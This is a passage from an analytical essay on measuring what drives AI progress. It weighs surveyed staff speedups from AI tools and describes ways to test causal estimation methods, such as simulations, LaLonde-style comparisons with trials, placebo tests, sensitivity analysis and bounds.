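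Few outside analysts believe the speedup was fourfold. Redwood Research's best guess was about 1.55 times, and METR suspected the staff had overestimated. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which programmers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. The survey was also informal. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.7 card that it was an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. People who use AI the most may have been the most likely to answer. Respondents may also have based their estimates on how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they took on only because AI made them quick.

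Todd estimates that a speedup of about 1.6 times would make progress 1.2 times as fast. The effect from the models used to build Mythos Preview was probably smaller, since staff had reported a median gain of only two times from Claude Opus 4.6. Neither effect is nearly large enough to account for a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3. This calculation is stronger evidence than the interviews against AI tools as the main cause of the jump, because anyone can repeat it with different assumptions. It still depends on a guess about how much faster the staff had become. Redwood Research recommends that an outside organization survey employees who understand exactly what the question means, and publish the wording with the answers.

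## Testing the methods themselves

Even with a better survey of Anthropic's staff, nobody would have a true figure to check the answers against, and every other method has the same problem. But researchers can test a method on cases where they know the answer, or where a sound method should find no effect. They can also check its forecasts when the trend in a driver changes.

### Planted answers

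The easiest test to run uses artificial data. A researcher specifies how compute and software determine a score, picks the true effects, generates scores for a set of models, adds noise, and runs the method as if the effects were unknown. Using the dates and compute of real models preserves the correlation between the two. After repeating this a thousand times, the researcher can see whether the estimates centre on the true effects and whether the 95% intervals contain them about 95% of the time.

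Six artificial models are enough to clarify the earlier dispute about whether a regression on past models would keep finding progress after the Transformer if developers had only scaled the Transformer up. Suppose an old recipe gains 1 point for each tenfold increase in compute, a new recipe gains 1.5, and nobody invents anything after year 2.

| Year | Recipe | Compute of the two models | Scores |
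|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 1 and 10 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | New | 10 and 100 | 1.5 and 3 |
| 3 | New | 100 and 1,000 | 3 and 4.5 |

Fitting score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + g × year gives b = 1.33 and g = 0.29. The compute needed for a given score seems to fall by 10^(0.29/1.33), or 1.7-fold, every year, although the simulated data were built with no fall in the last year. The same regression on years 2 and 3 alone correctly shows no progress. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Simulating the same history with the real dates and compute of the 2024 language-model study would show how large the error could have been there.

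Passing a test on simulated data shows only that a method works under the assumptions used to create the data. If those assumptions make developers' hidden skill unrelated to their compute, a regression can pass easily and still be badly wrong about real developers. For this reason, Whitfill built a correlation between skill and compute into the simulated data, and the regression failed the test.

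Researchers might hope to avoid this by modelling artificial data closely on real data. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, tested two ways of doing so. One assigns a fake treatment with no effect to untreated people, copying the real pattern of who gets treated. The other generates artificial people from distributions fitted to the real data. They used each method to choose among estimators of a job-training programme's effect, which they already knew from a randomized trial.

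Both methods did no better than random choice at finding the estimator with the least bias, and often did worse. In one case the estimator they chose was on average 30 to 37 times worse than the best one. They were better at predicting total error, because most of it came from random variation, which the artificial data reproduced well, but re-estimating on resampled data worked at least as well. Planted answers are therefore useful for checking whether a method works with noisy data and small samples, but they are a poor check for bias, which is the bigger worry for most claims about drivers.

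### LaLonde's comparison with a trial

A regression on past models can isolate a driver's effect only if the models are alike apart from that driver after adjusting for measured differences. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that nobody can test this assumption with the same observational data. Testing it requires an experiment or outside knowledge of how the models came about.

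Economists faced this problem with job training. The best-known test is LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). In the 1970s, an American programme randomly divided applicants with poor job prospects into two groups. One got a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, and the other got no help from the programme. Because the assignment was random, the later difference in earnings between the groups is an unbiased estimate of the programme's effect.

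LaLonde then analyzed the data as an economist without the trial's control group would have. He compared the trainees with people from two national surveys, using regressions to adjust for differences such as age, schooling, race and earlier earnings. He also tried smaller groups from the surveys that resembled the trainees more closely. The table gives the range of estimates across these groups when he adjusted for nearly every variable in the data.

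| Trainees | Effect on yearly earnings in the trial | Regression estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Women | $851 | −$99 to $2,919 |
| Men | $886 | −$1,228 to $1,466 |

Some of the spread is due to chance, since the standard errors run from about $350 to $1,100. But the estimates depended heavily on the comparison group, and the usual checks did not reliably identify the accurate ones. One comparison group of women had earned almost the same as the trainees before the programme, and its estimates hardly changed across regressions. An economist would have trusted those estimates, but they were about $2,100 too high. Another estimate came within $19 of the trial's result, but an economist would have rejected it because the two groups' earlier earnings differed by about $1,500.

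Modern methods do better in some cases. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, applied ten estimators to a subset of LaLonde's men for whom the trial found a gain of $1,794. Several estimates came close to that figure when the comparison group came from one survey, but estimates using the other survey ranged from $4 to $2,420. For LaLonde's original sample of men, most estimates were negative even after Imbens and Xu restricted the comparison to similar people.

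Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, had far richer data, with tax records for 327 million American adults. They used machine learning to predict what trainees would have earned without training, and compared the results with 37 randomized trials. The correlation was 0.93. The typical error was $2,073, against $2,126 for the trials themselves, which are noisy because they are small. LaLonde's type of regression had a typical error from bias alone of $4,485 on the same trials. The improvement needed both long work histories and flexible models. (Chetty also leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.)

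The question Chetty and colleagues ask may be more useful to AI researchers than the machine learning. LaLonde asked whether regressions reproduce a trial's results. Chetty and colleagues instead assume that their estimates are biased and use the 37 trials to learn how large the bias usually is. They can then attach a margin of about $4,000 to an estimate for a programme that no trial has tested.

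### An AI version

Openly trained models, whose developers publish their code, data and compute, would make a similar comparison possible:

1. Retrain an old recipe and a new one at several budgets, with several random seeds, and measure the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain. This plays the part of the trial.
2. Hide the old-recipe runs. Replace them with models that other developers released when that recipe was current, at whatever budgets those developers chose.
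3. Give analysts only the dates, compute and scores, and have them estimate the gain by regression before they see the experimental result.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of recipes and record the errors.

The second step matters most because it brings back the developers' own choices, which an experiment removes. If the errors are roughly normal, 37 pairs would be enough to estimate their typical size to within about 12%, while five pairs would be enough only to estimate it to within about 35%. The result could be discouraging. If regressions were typically off by a factor of 2, an estimate of threefold progress a year would have a 95% range from less than one, meaning no progress, to about 12-fold.

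In the closest existing study, *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used 52 open models to estimate how much text from each of eight fields, such as code or law, helps on each of 11 benchmarks. They then trained new models on the mixtures that their equation predicted to be best and worst, and the equation ranked them correctly. This test is easier than LaLonde's, because an equation can get a ranking right while misjudging the size of every effect. Much of the evidence was also already experimental, since 30 of the 52 models came from a project that had deliberately removed particular kinds of data.

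Their regression shows why this kind of variation helps. Larger models generally trained on more text, so the regression couldn't separate the effects of size and amount of data. The mix of data was nearly unrelated to size, so its effect was much easier to estimate.

Researchers can run such comparisons only at the model sizes they can afford to train, so even a method that passed many of them would be untested on larger models. Chetty and colleagues apply their error margin only to programmes similar to those in the trials, and they cite a study of Facebook advertising in which comparable methods did badly because Facebook had targeted the adverts using information that the researchers lacked. Leading AI developers similarly choose how much compute to use after experiments that outsiders never see.

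### Placebos

A placebo test applies the method where the true effect is zero. A researcher studying reasoning models can pretend they appeared in June 2022 and look for a bend in the trend at that date. A researcher studying compute can replace it with the sales of an unrelated industry. The third option is to test an outcome that the supposed cause should not affect. WeirdML might have served as one if somebody had chosen it in advance.

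LaLonde used earnings from 1975, before the training began. An AI equivalent would test whether a developer's 2025 compute helps explain the scores of its 2023 models, after adjusting for its 2023 compute. Later compute can't have raised earlier scores, so if it seems to explain them, the developers that later bought the most compute were probably better already, which is the hidden difference that biases regressions.

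One placebo result is not enough, because a real effect that is no different from a placebo effect will still be the larger of the two half the time. With n independent placebos, its chance of being the largest is 1/(n + 1). A real result therefore has to beat 19 placebos to be significant at the 5% level, and 99 at the 1% level. A developer that compares its newest release with ten earlier ones can't get a p-value below 1/11, or about 9%.

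A short record allows few tests with false dates. Comparing the slope in the year before a date with the slope in the year after takes two years of data, so a six-year record has only three separate windows. One contains the real event, which leaves two for placebos. Even if the real event shows the largest change in slope, it had a 1 in 3 chance of ranking first by luck. Moving the false date a month at a time produces dozens more results, but they aren't independent because they reuse the same models. Irrelevant drivers are much easier to find. If compute's fit to the time horizon ranks eighth among 20 steadily growing series, a fit at least that good has a 40% chance of arising from steady growth alone.

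Passing or failing a placebo test doesn't prove an estimate right or wrong. In the reanalysis by Imbens and Xu, all ten estimators showed training sharply reducing the men's 1975 earnings, even though the training hadn't happened yet. This was true even with the survey that had given nearly the right answer for later earnings. The trainees may have differed in some unmeasured way, or the failure may reflect only an important difference in 1975 earnings, which the main analysis adjusts for and the placebo test can't. LaLonde's misleading group of women passed the check on earlier earnings and still gave the wrong answer.

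More placebo outcomes help. Imbens and Xu put more trust in a study of lottery players that had six years of earlier earnings data and passed its placebo tests. In a study of AI developers, the performance of several earlier generations of each company's models would serve as placebo outcomes.

### Predicting a change of course

A causal model should beat a plain extrapolation when one of its drivers departs from trend. To test this fairly, a researcher fixes the model's elasticities and delays beforehand, enters the driver's actual path once it is known, and compares the two forecasts' errors.

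The table shows three forecasts of growth over the next two years for a time horizon that has grown 3.3-fold a year along with compute. The forecasts use the figures from the earlier discussion of compute slowdowns and leave out the months that algorithms take to respond.

| Forecast | If compute keeps its pace | If compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| Plain extrapolation | 10.9× | 10.9× |
| Compute matters, and algorithms keep their own pace | 10.9× | 5.9× |
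| Compute matters, and algorithms slow with it | 10.9× | 3.3× |

If compute keeps growing at the same pace, all three forecasts are equally good, and the researcher can't infer the cause from their success. If compute growth halves and the horizon grows fourfold, the extrapolation is off by a factor of 2.7 and the two causal forecasts by 1.5 and 1.2. That would be good evidence that compute matters, provided nothing else changed. The researcher would still need more models or a longer slowdown to choose between the two causal forecasts, because they differ by a factor of only 1.8, which is less than the uncertainty of many individual horizons.

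When the inputs to AI training grow together, an accurate forecast of benchmark scores is weak evidence of which input drives them. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and Miranda (2025) used three formulas to predict, from the results of cheaper models, how an expensive model would do at tasks such as solving mathematics problems. The first formula used training compute, the second used model size and amount of text, and the third used the probability that a model gives to correct solutions. All three predicted about equally well. The researchers also proved that the first formula follows from the second if developers balance size and text in the best way. Someone who had tried only the compute formula could easily have taken its success as proof that compute was the cause.

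Such formulas can become inaccurate when a factor they leave out changes. König and colleagues report that DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite several studies in which such a formula held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

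Until some driver does depart from its trend, a researcher can at least calculate how large an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the simplified form of Whitfill's formula,

estimated r = (r − cg) / (1 + c)

where, as before, r is the true rate of software progress, g the growth of datasets, and c the slope that relates hidden quality to log dataset size after removing the trend.

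Suppose datasets grow fourfold a year, so g = 1.39, and true software progress is threefold, so r = 1.10. If c is about 0.28, the estimate falls to 0.55, half the true value, and the researcher reports 1.7-fold progress instead of threefold. At that value of c, a developer with ten times the usual data also uses it 1.9 times as efficiently. Whether that is a large difference depends on how much hidden quality varies among developers. The correlation between hidden quality and log dataset size has to be 0.28 if the two vary equally, and 0.57 if hidden quality varies half as much.

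A sensitivity analysis can make a result look safer than it is. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared observational estimates with an experiment on two outcomes. The estimates closely matched the experiment on a general measure of performance but failed to match it on a more targeted one, even though the sensitivity analysis gave high robustness values for both. A high robustness value means that only a strong hidden cause could change the conclusion, but such a cause may still exist.

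### Bounds

Solving the formula for r turns an assumption about selection into a range for the answer. If a regression finds threefold progress a year and datasets grow fourfold, the true rate is:

| Largest c allowed, in either direction | True yearly software progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0× |
| 0.1 | 2.3× to 3.8× |
| 0.2 | 1.8× to 4.9× |
| 0.3 | 1.4× to 6.3× |

These are bounds, and unlike a confidence interval, they don't shrink as more models are added, because they describe ignorance about selection. Sampling error is separate and widens the range further.

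Advani and colleagues recommend trying several methods and reporting the lowest and highest results, which is a useful precaution. But methods can share a bias, so the truth may lie outside the range, as it did when all ten estimators found an effect on earnings in 1975. The range can also be too wide to use. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues compared models with similar training compute. Individual comparisons gave rises of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, which corresponds to software progress of 1.8-fold to about 14,000-fold.

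Bounds are most useful for checking a particular claim. In the example, the estimate implies that growth in data contributed more than software progress (1.39 versus 1.10). This holds only while c is below about 0.12, so even modest selection could reverse it. The claim that software improved at all is much more robust, because it fails only if c is below −0.44. More regressions of the same kind would not narrow either margin, but retraining experiments could, if they compared the recipes of well-resourced developers with everyone else's.
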